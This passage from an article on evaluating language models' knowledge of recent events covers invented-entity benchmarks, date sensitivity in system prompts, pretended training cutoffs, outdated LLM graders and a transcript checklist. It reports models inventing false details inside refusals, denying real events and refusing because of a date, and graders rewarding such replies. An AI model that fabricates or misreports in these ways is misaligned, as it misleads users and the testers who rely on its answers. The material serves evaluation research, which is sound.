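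AA-Omniscience covers fields such as law, health and software, and doesn't separate events after a model's cutoff from facts that the model never learned. It measures how readily a model guesses when it can't recall the answer, but a model could do well on it and still deny that the Brazilian runoff has happened.

### Abstentions that contain inventions

Most tests count a reply as safe if it declines to answer the question. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies closely and found specific claims about related matters in 23 of them. In 11 of the 64, or 17 percent, at least some of these claims were false or made up.

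One of the events Jung and Gonen invented is the "Delta Air train crash". Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that it knew of no such event, but added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen marked this as a hallucination. A grader that only looked for an admission of ignorance would pass the reply, and a user might remember the derailment as real. The sample is small, so 17 percent is a rough figure, but it is high enough that when a model declines to answer, a grader should still check every claim in its reply.

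The full benchmark has more than 62,000 invented names. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Polish Amarante municipal election", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The collection ends in 2023, so a few of the names may have become real since then. A web search suggested that 4.6 percent of those checked existed, and removing them didn't change the findings. Other researchers can use the same method to produce new names when the old ones become known.

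The wording of the questions made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated an invented event or other named thing as real 9 percent of the time when asked whether it existed, 31 percent when asked what the name referred to, and 28 percent when asked where the event took place. Testing a model only with "Did this happen?" will therefore make it look safer than it is with users who assume the event happened.

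Models that rarely invented things also tended to decline more questions about real, common things. This is the same trade-off as between models A and B, and it is another reason to include facts the model should know.

### The date in the system prompt

Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how much the date affects results on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, where it should make no difference. They gave six models the same questions and changed only the date, which ranged from 2024 to 2026.

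Between two such dates, a median of 6.6 percent of the answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the date by one day switched 4.3 percent. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the overall scores moved by only about 2 percentage points. But 6.6 percent of a 200-question test is 13 questions, and a developer looking at individual failures could mistake these switches for the effect of new training.

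Zahran and colleagues examined 11 evaluation programs and found that none fixes the date by default. They recommend fixing the date, saving it with the results and reporting it.

In a test of settled facts, the correct answer also depends on the date. If a tester writes the answer key for the Brazilian runoff in September and the software later inserts a December date into the prompt, the model will score points for saying the runoff hasn't happened. The tester should store a date with each question and save the complete prompt the model received.

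Repeating the questions under several dates also helps. The model's answer about the runoff should change between September and December, but not between December 5 and December 6. Some runs should leave the date out, as many products do. Dates far from the present can cause other problems. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates and found one in 1963 that lowered Llama 3.2 3B's instruction-following score by 21 points. They attribute the large losses in the Llama models mostly to refusals that the date triggered.

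### Pretending to an earlier cutoff

Waiting for new events is slow, so a tester might instead tell a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. If the pretended cutoff were December 2020, any later event could be used as a test question. Researchers also use this instruction to test how well models forecast events that have already happened.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B a plain instruction to ignore everything after a given date, and found that the models only partly complied. When asked directly about later events, the models answered as if they didn't know about them 65 to 81 percent of the time. When asked about the consequences of such events, they gave the answer that fitted the earlier date only 39 to 62 percent of the time.

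Reasoning step by step often made this worse. On the questions about consequences, it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the model brought up facts from after its pretended cutoff. The rate rose to 66.4 percent when the model was prompted to restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it.

Even if a model perfectly follows an instruction to pretend it doesn't know who won an election, that only shows it can play a role. It may behave differently when it lacks the fact. While it pretends, the result is still in its weights, and the names and dates may seem familiar to it in a way that those of a new event don't.

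The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. Asai and colleagues asked models whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, telling them to act as if their knowledge stopped as much as nine years before the event. They scored "No" as the correct answer. That suits a test of whether a model can ignore what it knows, but a model whose knowledge really stopped before the event should reply that it has no record of it. Training a model to answer "No" would teach it to deny events it doesn't know about.

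### Graders that are out of date

Tests with thousands of open-ended replies usually rely on another language model to grade them, and that model has a training cutoff too. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when the boxer George Foreman died. The correct answer is March 21, 2025. A model with older data might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", and they warn that the grader could give this a high score because it sounds reasonable. A grader may also make the opposite error and mark a correct report of an event as an invention because the event is missing from its training data, much as Gemini 3 took real products for fictional ones.

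The grader needs the reference answer, the date of the event, the date in the model's prompt and the model's cutoff. The grader's own prompt should also have a fixed date, since Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered graders' verdicts. The grader also needs more categories than "answered" and "declined", so that it can record a denial separately from an abstention.

A grader's ordinary mistakes make models look more alike than they are. The grader in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. If it misjudges abstentions and answers at the same rate, two models that abstain on 90 and 10 percent of the questions will appear to abstain on about 80 and 20 percent.

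*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks its grading instructions. Each test prompt has a short *rubric* that explains what a good reply must do. The researchers write several possible replies, people label them as acceptable or not, and the grader scores them using the rubric. When the grader and the people disagree, a researcher works out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label is wrong. In the actual test, the grader scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7.

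The confabulated, denying, over-hedged and good replies about the Brazilian runoff would suit this procedure. If a rubric lets the denying reply pass, the tester should rewrite the rubric before grading any model. Taking the median of five scores reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader wrongly treats Foreman as alive, because the grader will probably make the same mistake all five times.

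### A checklist for judging a transcript

Automatic scores can still miss things that a careful reader would notice, so it is worth reading some of the transcripts in full, including the system prompt and any searches. These questions apply to a single transcript:

1. What date did the model have, and did it come from the prompt, a document or a guess?
2. On that date, was the matter settled or still open?
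3. Could the model have known the answer from its training data, the prompt or a file?
4. If it had a search tool, did it use it, and could its query have found the answer?
5. Does the reply put the event on the right side of the present, including in its verb tenses?
6. Where does each name, figure and link come from? Check these even if the reply begins with "I don't know".
7. If the model declined, did it give the true reason, such as its cutoff, a missing file or a private matter?
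8. Did it pass on what it did know, such as the date of the vote or where to find the result?
9. If the user reported something new, did the model avoid both denying it and vouching for it?
10. Does the strength of each hedge match how likely the answer is to be wrong?
11. If the model's reasoning is visible, does it treat real documents as fictional or the user as a tester?
12. Would the verdict be the same if the model's guess had turned out the other way? If a flat "Lula won" passes only because he did win, the grader is rewarding luck.
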